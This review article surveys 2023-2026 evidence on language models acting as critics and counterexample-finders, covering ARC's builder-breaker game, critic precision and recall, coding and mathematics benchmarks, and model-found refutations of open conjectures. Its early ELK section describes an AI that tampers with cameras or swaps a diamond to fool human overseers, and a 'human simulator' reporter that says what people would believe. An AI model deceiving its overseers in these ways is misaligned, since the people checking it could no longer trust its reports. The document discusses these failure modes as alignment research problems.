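# How well language models find counterexamples and criticise technical arguments: the evidence from 2023 to 2026

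## What a builder-breaker task asks of a model

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Part of it concerns systems more capable than any that exist. Researchers can't yet run the experiments that would settle questions about these systems, so they argue on paper. A builder-breaker task is a structured form of this argument in which a builder proposes a method, a breaker describes a case where it fails, the builder repairs it, and the exchange repeats. The failing case is a counterexample, meaning a specific case that satisfies a claim's conditions but makes the claim false.

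A large language model could play either builder or breaker. Interest in models as breakers comes from a widely discussed plan to hand more and more alignment research to AI agents. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that this could go badly wrong even if no agent sabotages anything, because much of the research consists of "fuzzy tasks" that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement errs systematically. Errors would then pile up unnoticed. A competent breaker is one obvious remedy. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* lists anticipating safety issues and skill at messy conceptual work among the abilities that AI systems would need before people could safely defer to them.

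### One round, with a diamond

The rules come from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets them out using a toy problem about a diamond.

The diamond sits in a SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that an AI operates. The AI's core is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera will show next. People judge samples of predicted footage, a model learns to predict their judgements, and the system searches for actions whose footage looks good. Many action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a convincing fake, or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look perfect. But the predictor predicted that footage correctly, so it seems that its computation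 must somewhere have represented the swap or the tampering. The open problem is how to extract that information.

The builder moves first and proposes a reporter, an extra output attached to the predictor's internal computation that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Nobody can supply reliable answers for the incomprehensible action sequences. So the builder trains the reporter only where people are sure of the answer, for example on cases in which a weak AI runs the actuators and any tampering is clumsy and obvious. The builder hopes that honest answering will carry over to the hard cases. This hope has some basis, because the predictor has already computed what happens and passing that on seems the natural way to answer.

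The breaker replies with a test case in which the predictor and people both reason with Bayes nets, but different ones. A Bayes net is a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which, so that observing some of them yields probabilities for the rest. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there, while a person's has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack".

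Now the builder has to say what the reporter should do in that world. It should go through the predictor's points, find the diamond, and set the person's variable to match. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the direct translator.

The breaker's main move is to describe a bad reporter that the same training could produce. This reporter takes the predicted footage and the actions, computes what a person watching would conclude, and gives that as its answer, without using what the predictor worked out about the diamond. The person was right on every training question, so this "human simulator" and the direct translator give the same answers and get the same scores, and nothing in the data favours the honest one. If people made labelling mistakes, the data would favour the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes. Once the vault's AI finds a plan subtle enough to fool a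 human viewer, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

The builder may still contest the scenario by demanding more detail and looking for an inconsistency, or by arguing that training would find the direct translator. An obvious objection is that no real neural network is a tidy Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues grant this but keep the counterexample, so the breaker wins the round. They argue that Bayes nets are a plausible way to reason about some things some of the time, and that it would be odd for a sound method to cope with messy predictors but fail on a simple one.

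In the builder's next proposal, a trusted human operates the vault, tries to fool other humans, and labels the footage. Suppose the camera software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets training questions wrong, so the old counterexample no longer works. The breaker responds with a reporter that reasons as well as possible using human concepts, which includes checking all hundred vulnerabilities. This reporter passes training but fails on an attack that relies on transistor physics no human knows.

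The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also ran the game as a public contest. It evaluated 30 distinct proposals from 25 people, awarded $70,000 in prizes for eight of them, and promised to publish the proposals with their counterexamples (*ELK First Round Contest Winners*, 2022).

### Why a conceivable failure counts

In the diamond example, the breaker showed only that training could produce the human simulator, not that it would. That is enough under ARC's rules, because the aim is a method that works in the worst case, however far developers scale up their models and whatever those models learn. Paul Christiano and colleagues fear that a method which works on AI of roughly human ability might break soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to invent a replacement. Christiano also gives a practical reason in *My research methodology* (2021), the essay behind ARC's rules. He points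 out that thinking of one story about how an algorithm fails is often easier than working out how it behaves in practice, so a researcher can get through many ideas quickly.

The rule has limits. The breaker in the diamond game must argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it has the information to know better. Swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with it qualifies, but replacing its carbon atoms one at a time over many years does not, since people could reasonably disagree about whether that is theft. ARC also excludes silly reporters, such as one that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", arguing that ordinary training techniques would rule them out. The breaker may give a vague counterexample to save time, but must be able to make it more precise on demand.

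That still requires a lot of judgment. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked in a comment on Christiano's essay how to tell when a failure story is compelling enough to abandon an algorithm. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until it is proven implausible, and called this a low bar.

Abram Demski (2022), in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, argues that the game doesn't need the worst-case rule. The builder can claim that a method will *probably* work, but must then give probabilistic arguments. If a counterexample looks unlikely, the builder must write down the assumption that makes it unlikely. The breaker can attack that assumption, and even an improbable counterexample may count against the method if it suggests many others like it whose combined probability is too large to dismiss. The breaker can also accept the assumptions and look for a case that fits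 every one of them and still ends badly. In both versions of the game, the breaker points out what the builder's argument fails to rule out, without predicting that it will happen. Demski's example is wireheading, where a system trained by reward manipulates the reward signal itself. Alignment researchers who raise it can sound as if they expect it to happen, but their point is that reward signals alone cannot rule it out.

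Demski also prefers to see the two players as collaborators. Both want to know which proposals hold up, but the builder tries to avoid rejecting a good one and the breaker tries to avoid accepting a bad one. A helpful breaker therefore looks for the counterexample that rules out as many similar proposals as possible. If the breaker can find only a fiddly technical objection, that is a mildly good sign for the builder's proposal.

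One commenter on Demski's post thought the practice tends to make people treat speculative dangers as settled, discard simple approaches that an experiment might have vindicated, and end up with strange solutions. Demski replied that the builder is free to argue back, and that giving counterexamples too much weight may be a fault in how people play the game rather than in the game itself. Both may be right. The complaint has some force when a model plays the breaker, because an objection that only sounds decisive can lead a researcher to abandon a good idea.

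### Four skills

Being a good breaker takes at least four abilities, and a model could have some without the others.

*Proposing a failing case* is the part that takes invention. The human simulator, for example, is easy to follow once stated but far from obvious from the builder's proposal. ARC's breaker first tries to defeat a whole category of methods at once, and asks the builder for more detail only when that proves difficult.

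*Checking that the case really fails* is a separate task, and Christiano gives an example from his own research. He had an objection to imitative generalization, a method that searches for models of the world that humans can understand. He imagined an AI that predicts everything by simulating physics at the level of atoms. This turned out to be impossible, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. He then found that a weaker version, in which the AI's concepts are merely alien to humans and somewhat lower-level, caused the same problem. A breaker therefore needs to look for inconsistencies in its own objection and, when it finds one, check whether a weaker version still holds.

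*Judging how much an objection matters* means judging its centrality, or how much the position as a whole depends on the point under attack. For example, a correct objection to a footnote does not refute the proposal.

*Recognising when no valid objection is left* deserves more attention than it gets. Christiano and colleagues want a training strategy for which they can't think of any counterexample "despite trying hard", and Christiano guessed in 2021 that the chance of finding such a strategy was between 25 and 50 per cent. When he can't think of another failure story, he fills in more details of the algorithm and looks again. If he still can't find one once the algorithm is fully precise, the next step is to build it and see how it works in practice. A model that objects to everything is no help at this point, because its objections would look the same whether the proposal was sound or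 hopeless.

### Precision, recall and who decides

An objection is any argument that a proposal fails, with or without a counterexample. It is valid if it shows a real fault, and false if the alleged fault is not there. Researchers who test critic models (language models prompted or trained to point out faults) mostly need to know a critic's precision, which is the share of its objections that are valid, and its recall, which is the share of the real faults that it finds.

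In a hypothetical example, a proposal has 5 real faults and a critic raises 10 objections. Four of the objections are valid, each about a different fault, so the critic's precision is 4/10, or 40%, and its recall is 4/5, or 80%. Recall alone would make this critic look good, even though a researcher who spends half an hour on each objection would spend three of the five hours on faults that don't exist.

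Precision and recall are each easy to inflate alone. A critic that raises only its safest objection can reach 100% precision while finding one of the 5 faults, which is 20% recall. Another could list 100 objections, hit each fault once, and have 100% recall with 5% precision, but reading the list would take 50 hours. How much the false objections matter depends on how long they take to check. Under worst-case rules one valid counterexample ends the round, so a breaker that is wrong nine times in ten may be perfectly useful if each check takes a second, but close to useless if each takes an expert an afternoon.

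Computing recall requires knowing all the real faults, and nobody knows them for an open problem in alignment. Recall is also undefined for a sound proposal, because it has no faults to find. A test of whether a model can recognise that no valid objection is left must therefore include sound work and count how often the model raises no objection to it. Even then, if a critic has low recall, its failure to object is weak evidence that a proposal is sound.

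A builder-breaker task needs a checker, something or someone that decides whether an objection is valid. The most reliable check is to run a program. If a critic claims that a piece of code crashes on an empty list, the code can be run on an empty list. In mathematics, formal verification uses a proof checker to confirm that every step of a proof, written in a language such as Lean, follows from stated rules, though people still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. Other tasks compare objections with an answer key of known errors, such as those that experimenters planted or that an author later admitted. If the key is incomplete, a valid objection to an unlisted error is counted as false, and the critic's precision looks worse than it is.

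Where none of these exist, experts rate the objection. In *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues describe having experts score critiques of arguments on seven criteria, including separate scores for correctness and centrality. Rating one critique takes at least several minutes and sometimes more than half an hour, and the raters usually discuss large disagreements. Epoch AI reports models' performance on such informal arguments by comparing their ratings with the experts'.

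Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts fields by how people evaluate work in them. In some, people check whether a number goes up. In ordinary science, they rely heavily on experiments and formal methods. In what he calls conceptual research, people think and argue about a claim, and no later result shows who was right. He considers the human record there fairly weak, and points to disagreements that last a very long time. Critiques of alignment methods that nobody can test yet are conceptual research, and the diamond game is a clear example.

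This is why so much of the relevant evidence comes from mathematics, code and peer review. Anyone can check a numerical counterexample to a conjecture by computing it, or run a program on an input to see whether it fails. Criticisms in peer review are harder to verify, but they concern a finished document, and other reviewers, the authors or a later correction can confirm them. Experimenters in these fields can measure proposing and checking without too much effort, and sometimes judgements of importance as well.

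Christiano identified a drawback of this substitution when he compared his method with theoretical computer science. A theorist can specify a hard case completely, for example by listing every vertex and edge of a graph on which an algorithm runs slowly, but a story about how a future AI goes wrong never becomes fully precise, because too much is happening in the world. He thought the difference was usually one of degree. However, the alignment breaker must also persuade someone that the case could arise at all, which the theorist mostly doesn't have to do.

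## Counterexample tests scored by a program or proof checker

A model's ability to find counterexamples is easiest to test when the claim is already known to be false and a machine can confirm the failing case. Programming contests supply plenty of such claims, because contestants submit programs that look right but fail on some inputs. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) built a benchmark called REFUTE from 324 wrong submissions to the contest site Codeforces. The model sees the problem and the faulty program, and must produce an input on which the program fails.

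### Breaking a faulty program

Sinha and colleagues illustrate the task with a knapsack problem. Given items that each have a weight and a price, a program must pick the most valuable selection that stays within a weight limit. The faulty program sorts the items by price per kilogram and takes each one that still fits. This often works. For example, if the limit is 10 kg and the only items weigh 7 kg and 3 kg, the program takes both, which is the best selection.

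Now suppose the limit is 9 kg, and there is one 7 kg item worth $8 and three 3 kg items worth $3 each. The program takes the 7 kg item first because it is worth about $1.14 per kilogram and the others are worth $1. Nothing else fits in the remaining 2 kg, so the program reports $8, but the three small items together weigh 9 kg and are worth $9.

The model writes a short script that prints its input, which lets it build inputs too large to type out. The evaluator runs the script, and a validator checks that the input obeys the limits in the problem statement. The evaluator then runs the faulty program and a correct one on that input, and the model succeeds if their outputs differ. The 10 kg input would pass the validator but fail this test because the outputs would match. Any valid input that makes the outputs differ counts, and nobody has to judge the model's explanation.

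The best models of early 2025 did badly, finding counterexamples for fewer than 9% of the programs. OpenAI's o3-mini, on its high reasoning setting, scored 8.9% after seeing three worked examples. DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.6% when it could run code up to ten times before answering. Without running code, R1 gave 45 answers that failed because the inputs were invalid. Running code stopped these failures, but it did not improve o3-mini's score.

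### Why solving came easier than refuting

Sinha and colleagues estimate that o3-mini could solve 48.7% of the same problems from scratch. They calculated this from its Codeforces rating and did not run the model on the problems. Codeforces ratings work like chess ratings, so a solver with rating *r* solves a problem with rating *p* with probability 1/(1 + 10^((*p* − *r*)/400)). With a rating of 2130, o3-mini would have an even chance on a problem rated 2130 and about a 9% chance on one rated 2530. The 48.7% is the average of these probabilities over REFUTE's problems.

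Refuting a solution might be harder than writing one, because a solver can use any method that works, including one it has seen many times, whereas a breaker has to follow somebody else's method and find where it goes wrong. Even finding the faulty line may not be enough, because the breaker also needs an input on which the fault changes the output. One of the REFUTE prompts includes a sample debugging session on a program that sometimes stores −1 as the amount of a chemical. An extra check shows that the program makes a mistake of this kind on the problem's own sample input but still prints the right answer. The session ends only after the original and a repaired version have run on small random inputs until their outputs differ.

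Showing the models a correct solution made little difference. o3-mini rose from 8.6% to 9.3%, and R1 fell from 5.8% to 4.6%. Using the correct solution to check random inputs helped more. DeepSeek-V3, one of the weaker solvers, broke 15.1% of the faulty programs when it wrote a generator of random inputs and the evaluators compared the faulty program with the correct one on those inputs. It broke only 4.0% when it had to write its own slow but simple solution for the comparison. On average, 35% of such attempts ended in a false counterexample, usually because the model's own solution was wrong. So the models struggled at least partly because they had no reliable answer to compare with.

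The gap is also partly due to how Sinha and colleagues chose the programs. To get subtle errors, they prioritised programs that had passed all of the official tests before another contestant broke them. They also excluded 58 programs that random inputs could break within a minute. If o3-mini had been given those 58 as well and broken every one, its score would have been about 87 out of 382, or 23%. They removed the easiest problems, but applied no comparable filter for problems that were hard to solve. REFUTE therefore supports the claim that models found subtle errors in other people's programs much harder to expose than the problems were to solve, but not the broader claim that refuting is harder than solving. Subtle errors are still the relevant case for a breaker, because people need little help finding obvious ones.

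All of these models are now obsolete. In *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark built from competition problems, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code at least 98.1% of the time in every band of Codeforces difficulty tested, up to a rating of about 1900, whereas REFUTE's problems go up to 3500. Nobody appears to have published REFUTE scores for a current model, and in October 2026 *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) still cited the original figures. Models have quite possibly improved as much at refuting as at solving, but there are no REFUTE results to confirm or rule this out.

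The closest recent test on code concerns refactoring, which means rewriting a program's structure without changing what it does. In *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026), models judged whether a refactoring had changed the program's behaviour and supported the verdict with a runnable test. GPT-5.4's main difficulty was detecting the change. Over five rounds, it made 20 errors on cases where the behaviour had changed. In 10 of them it judged that nothing had changed, and in 4 it wrongly reported that the code would not compile. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B had more trouble producing a test that showed the change. Seven of its tests did not compile and eight ran without exposing the change, while in eight cases it missed the change. REFUTE can't measure whether a model notices a bug, because its prompt states that there is one.

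### Counterexamples in university mathematics

Mathematical counterexamples are harder to score, because running a program does not settle most statements about, say, topological spaces. *One Example Shown, Many Concepts Known! Counterexample-Driven Conceptual Reasoning in Mathematical LLMs* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CounterMath, a benchmark of 1,216 statements from textbooks of counterexamples in algebra, topology, real analysis and functional analysis. A model decides whether each statement is true and is meant to justify its answer with an example.

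The main score is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, true and false. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 60.1 out of 100, GPT-4o scored 59.0, and the best open model scored 41.8.

This is weaker evidence than REFUTE's. A model can guess the verdict without producing an example, and because most of the statements are true, much of the test is about recognising sound claims. Yinghui Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare the models' examples with the textbook's. By GPT-4o's count, o1-preview gave examples in 55.8% of its answers, and 39.8% of the examples fully matched the textbook's. People who reviewed 100 cases agreed with GPT-4o's comparisons 93.5% of the time. However, a valid counterexample can differ from the textbook's, and the procedure doesn't check that an example has the properties claimed for it.

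In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model to propose a counterexample in ordinary language and another to prove in Lean that it works. They had far too few existing problems for training, so they made new ones by removing a condition from a proven theorem. For example, removing "greater than 2" from the theorem "every prime greater than 2 is odd" leaves the claim "every prime is odd", which 2 refutes. Starting from 321,929 theorems, they generated about 575,000 candidate problems. Some of these have no counterexample, because a theorem may still hold without the removed condition.

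In each round of training, the two models attempted a large batch of problems, Lean checked the proofs, and the researchers fine-tuned both models on the successes. A model trained this way learns nothing from problems it never solves, so Zenan Li and colleagues added a smaller reward for proposals that violate the removed condition. Any counterexample must violate it, since otherwise the original theorem would apply. In the prime example, 1 violates the condition because it is not greater than 2, but it isn't a counterexample because it isn't prime. With the extra reward, the trained pair solved about 49% of validation problems at the first attempt, up from 43%.

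The main test was a Lean version of CounterMath with 1,058 problems. The trained pair solved 222 at the first attempt, while the best existing prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, solved 127. With nine attempts, the pair solved 302 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 224. The Lean version contains errors, so a perfect score may not be possible.

Most of the gain came from better proofs. Before this training, the two models together solved 14.1% at the first attempt. Training only the proposer raised this to 15.2%, training only the prover raised it to 19.1%, and training both raised it to 20.9%. These figures don't isolate skill at proposing counterexamples, because Lean accepts any valid proof that a counterexample exists, even if it uses a different counterexample from the one proposed. Zenan Li and colleagues report that the prover often failed to use the proposer's suggestion.

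The paper also gives an example of an error that a proof checker can't catch. One conjecture said that a certain term of a sequence is never 523, so a counterexample needs a sequence in which that term is 523. An earlier draft set the target as a sequence in which the term is not 523, and labelled as correct a model's answer in which the term was 0. That answer met the stated target but didn't refute the conjecture. A corrected version of the paper explains the mistake.

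Zouak and colleagues removed conditions from theorems too, but replaced Lean with a separate Python program for each conjecture. The program takes the object the model proposes, such as a matrix, and checks in a fraction of a second whether it meets the remaining conditions and violates the conclusion. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the programs. One of the researchers independently judged 177 of their results and agreed with 97.7%.

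Six commercial models from the DeepSeek and Gemini families refuted between 42% and 58% of 201 test conjectures at the first attempt. These scores are much higher than those on REFUTE, but the gap isn't a reliable measure of progress because the two tests cover different subjects and select their claims in opposite ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro had already found a working counterexample to each conjecture in this test set, while REFUTE left out programs that random inputs could easily break. The result does show that current models can often refute a false undergraduate claim that another model has already refuted.

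### What feedback from a checker changes

A breaker in a builder-breaker task might be able to use a checker while it works. In *CRAFT*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 50 claims about machine learning and optimisation. Each model first judged the claim true, false or uncertain and gave its reasons. A program then searched for a counterexample. The model saw any counterexample the program found and could revise its answer. If the program found none, the model was told that too, which could lead it to withdraw a false objection.

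This feedback improved accuracy or left it unchanged for every model. Qwen2.5-7B went from 39 correct answers to 47 (78% to 94%). But accuracy counts a missed error and a false alarm on a true claim equally, so the eight extra correct answers don't show how much the feedback reduced false alarms. If the search is poor, its failure to find a counterexample is also weak evidence that the claim is true. And since the program does the most inventive part of the task, finding the counterexample, the model's improvement is in revising its judgement.

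In *ClaimScope* (Akhtar, 2026), the model had to propose the counterexamples, and the checker only tested them. The 72 claims, 39 false and 33 true, concern optimisers, simple recurrences and 2×2 matrices. Akhtar tested one small model, Qwen3-8B, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Its verdicts had perfect recall, since it called all 39 false claims false, but it also called 26 of the 33 true claims false. It offered a counterexample for each of these 65 claims, and only 15 (23%) were valid.

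Feedback from the checker raised the number of false claims for which the model had working counterexamples from 15 to 23. A general warning that its counterexample might be wrong didn't change that number. With checker feedback, the number of false alarms hardly changed, and none of the readable revisions changed a verdict. Akhtar also found a mundane explanation for the gain. Many of the recurrence counterexamples specified a number of steps that didn't match the length of their list of inputs. A mechanical rule that corrected the number of steps produced the same 23 working counterexamples without asking the model again.

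The contrast with CRAFT makes sense, because a claim may still be false for some other reason after a checker rejects one counterexample. The rejection therefore gives the model little reason to revise its judgment of the claim. A thorough search that finds no counterexample is better evidence that the claim is true, but this is possible only when someone can build such a search.

### Telling the model that a fault exists

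REFUTE's prompt states that the code is buggy, and the prompt in *Learning to Disprove* asks for an example to prove that one exists. The model therefore never has to decide whether to object. It can keep looking, knowing that there should be something to find, and it is not penalised for a habit of objecting to everything. A breaker facing an open conjecture or a new alignment proposal doesn't know whether there is a flaw to find.

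Zouak and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 347 true theorems. They used two styles of prompt, one matching the counterexample task and one asking directly whether the theorem was true or false. They ran the test before training and after three kinds of training on false conjectures.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | False conjectures refuted | True theorems recognised, counterexample prompt | True theorems recognised, direct question |
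|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 27% | 36% |
| Fine-tuned on counterexamples | 35% | 0% | 21% |
| Then reinforcement learning, with partial credit | 50% | 34% | 73% |
| Then reinforcement learning, without partial credit | 50% | 65% | 84% |

All four versions recognised fewer true theorems under the counterexample prompt, with drops of 9 to 39 percentage points. The untrained model scored low partly because the strict marking counted an answer as wrong if the model didn't commit to it. Still, the prompt's wording clearly affected whether these models found fault with true theorems.

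Fine-tuning on counterexamples alone did the most damage. Every training example was a false conjecture with its counterexample, and the model learned to answer any claim with something in the form of a counterexample. It no longer recognised any true theorems under that prompt. The same thing happened in all four training runs and in Gemma-3-4B, a model from another family.

Reinforcement learning with the Python checker repaired much of this, even though every conjecture in that training was also false. How well the model recognised true theorems depended heavily on the reward. One version gave partial credit for an object that met the remaining conditions but didn't violate the conclusion, and deducted points when the model declined to offer a counterexample. The other version did neither. Zouak and colleagues attribute the difference to the partial credit, although the penalty for declining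 would seem to have a similar effect. These are small models, and a frontier model may be much less susceptible to these effects. But both reinforcement-learning versions refuted half of the false conjectures, so they would have scored the same on a test made up only of false claims.

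## Open conjectures refuted with language models, and how often attempts succeed

An open conjecture is a mathematical claim that nobody is known to have proved or refuted, so nobody can tell the model that a counterexample exists. Models nevertheless refuted a number of open conjectures in 2026, two of them famous. These cases show that a model can find a counterexample that specialists missed for decades. Measuring how often such searches succeed requires lists of problems that researchers fixed before running the model.

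### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that move every point of space to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. The Jacobian determinant of such a map, calculated from its partial derivatives, measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) has determinant 1 everywhere, and the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²) reverses it.

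A constant nonzero Jacobian determinant stops a map from folding or crushing space around any point. But the map might still send two distant points to the same place, and then it can't be reversed. A counterexample needs both a constant nonzero determinant and two points that land in the same place. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, explains in Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* that either property is easy to get without the other. Ludwig Kraus stated the two-dimensional version of the conjecture in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller extended it to any number of dimensions in 1939. Several mathematicians, some eminent, later claimed proofs that contained subtle errors.

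In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted a counterexample on X that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. It sends a point (x, y, z), whose coordinates may be complex numbers, to the point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, and the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). The shared image is quick to check. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), for example, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. The first coordinate is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

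A change of variables makes the determinant easier to check. Where x isn't 0, let r = 1/x and t = y + 1/x, and call the three outputs a, b and c. Then a = t² + rt − ct³ and b = 4t + 2r − 3ct². The map from (x, y, z) to (t, r, c) has determinant −x, and the map from (t, r, c) to (a, b, c) has determinant 2r = 2/x. The original map's determinant is their product, −2. It is also −2 at x = 0, because the determinant is a polynomial and therefore continuous.

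The same variables explain the collisions. Eliminating r leaves ct³ − 2t² + bt − 2a = 0. For a given output, this is a cubic in t, which usually has three solutions, so a typical output comes from three different inputs.

Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. The two-dimensional version is still open, though computer calculations have confirmed it for polynomials of degree up to 100.

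Little is public about how Alpöge and the model divided the work. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026), Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago suggested the problem, and several independent mathematicians verified the answer. When Lee wrote, Alpöge had not published his prompts or the model's output. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026), a survey of mathematics papers that used AI, cites a write-up that names both Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 as authors. Press accounts do not mention how many attempts Alpöge made, or whether he tried other conjectures first.

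Lee thinks the counterexample was hard to find because the space of possible maps is enormous. The highest-degree polynomial in Alpöge's map has degree 7, and three general polynomials of degree 7 in three variables have 360 coefficients in total. Some mathematicians were unimpressed by what the counterexample teaches. Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University said it mostly shows that there are "a lot of polynomials", and Mathew said it would be nice to have a story that explains it. A breaker can win a round without an explanation, but the builder wants one because a counterexample alone gives little idea of how to repair a claim or whether a repair is possible.

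### The unit distance conjecture

Other counterexamples take far more work to confirm. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly 1 unit apart.

Placing *n* points 1 apart along a line gives *n* − 1 pairs at distance 1, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős rescaled the grid to get n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The fraction in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than linearly. He conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, meaning that the number of pairs is at most n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) is a term that goes to zero.

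Because the conjecture is about how the number of pairs grows with n, a counterexample has to be an infinite family of point arrangements, with a proof that this number reaches n^(1 + δ) for some fixed δ above zero.

The model's construction extends Erdős's grid. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Counting changes of sign and order, this puts 16 grid points at distance √65 from any given grid point. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 gives each point away from the edge 16 neighbours at distance 1. The two ways come from the prime factors of 65, 5 and 13. Including 17 as well would double the number of neighbours to 32, but it would also make the circle larger, so the grid would need more points to contain it. The number of unit distances therefore grows close to linearly with the number of points.

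Mathematicians treat the points of the grid as numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. OpenAI's model kept the set of primes fixed and moved to increasingly large number systems of a similar kind, called number fields. As the degree (size) of the field increases, the same prime can split into more factors, and each factor adds a choice. If the degree is 2f, a typical point has at least B^f neighbours at distance 1, and the total number of points, *n*, is at most A^f, where A and B are constants above 1. It follows that B^f is at least n^(log B / log A). The number of neighbours per point therefore grows at least as fast as a fixed power of *n*, which the conjecture ruled out.

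The hard part is keeping B above 1, because larger fields tend to be more complicated in ways that cancel the gain. The proof needs an infinite sequence of fields in which this complication stays limited, and Golod and Shafarevich had shown decades earlier how to build such sequences. The resulting points form a lattice in 2f dimensions. The last step projects a bounded piece of this lattice onto the plane so that the chosen differences all have length exactly 1.

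The original proof gave no value for δ. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), in which nine mathematicians shorten the proof and comment on it, gives a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. One of the nine, Will Sawin, sharpened every step and proved in *An Explicit Lower Bound for the Unit Distance Problem* (2026) that some arrangements have more than n^1.014 pairs. Even this bound stays below 2*n* until *n* is above 10²¹, so the advantage would not be visible in any arrangement one could draw.

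Experts had to confirm all this. Sawin records that Lijie Chen ran the model at OpenAI and that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof. They then asked Daniel Litt, who knew the relevant number theory, to check it, and he writes in the joint paper that he soon convinced himself it was correct. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks the checking went smoothly partly because the whole argument fits into a few pages, and suggests that people might have been less willing to spend time on the details of a longer one. This counterexample was therefore much harder for a human reader to check than the Jacobian one, though both are equally definite once checked.

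### Why the specialists had missed it

In Alon and colleagues, several contributors try to explain why the model found the counterexample before a person did. Thomas Bloom writes that a person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős firmly believed, expect other number fields to be worth exploring, and know enough class field theory to recognise that the fields they wanted already existed. Sawin adds a technical reason why someone might have given up early. If you replace Erdős's number system with any other single one, the natural generalisation gives the same leading growth, so nothing suggests that changing the field helps. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample out of number fields. He thought of letting their degree increase, but found this intimidating because such calculations are hard to keep track of and often fail.

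Timothy Gowers had thought about the problem a little and never considered that the conjecture might be false. He suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. The first hint here would be "look for a counterexample". That is nominally one bit of information, but it was more informative than that to people who were confident the conjecture was true.

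The model apparently didn't need the hint. Arul Shankar read its chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer, and reports that the model spent most of it trying to construct a counterexample. He attributes the success to some combination of good intuition, willingness to try approaches unlikely to work and a predisposition to attempt constructions. Of these, only intuition is a form of judgement. A model that looked for counterexamples to every conjecture would have behaved the same way on this problem, so we can't tell from one success whether this model used judgement.

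Gowers misheard the news and believed for an evening that the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it was a disproof, because he could more easily imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, though he doesn't claim this is what happened. Bloom was also a little less surprised when he heard that the result was a counterexample, and notes that a proof would probably have required new geometric tools. If they are right, current models are somewhat better suited to refuting conjectures than to proving them, which is encouraging for their use in finding flaws. However, Shankar describes the construction as an original and ingenious idea, and Tsimerman warns that proofs always look obvious once they are finished.

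Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same group of experts would have found the counterexample if someone had assembled them and asked for one, but nobody had a reason to. She also points out that the result doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

OpenAI later measured how often its models solve this problem with different amounts of computation, which is information most announcements don't give. But it chose this problem because a model had already solved it. The original solution came from a run over a collection of Erdős problems, and the announcement reports only the attempt that succeeded.

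### Success rates on hard problems

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not." He also objected that the cost, the number of attempts and the amount of human guidance often go unreported. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) quote him in *FrontierMath Erdős* and aim to report their own attempts more fully.

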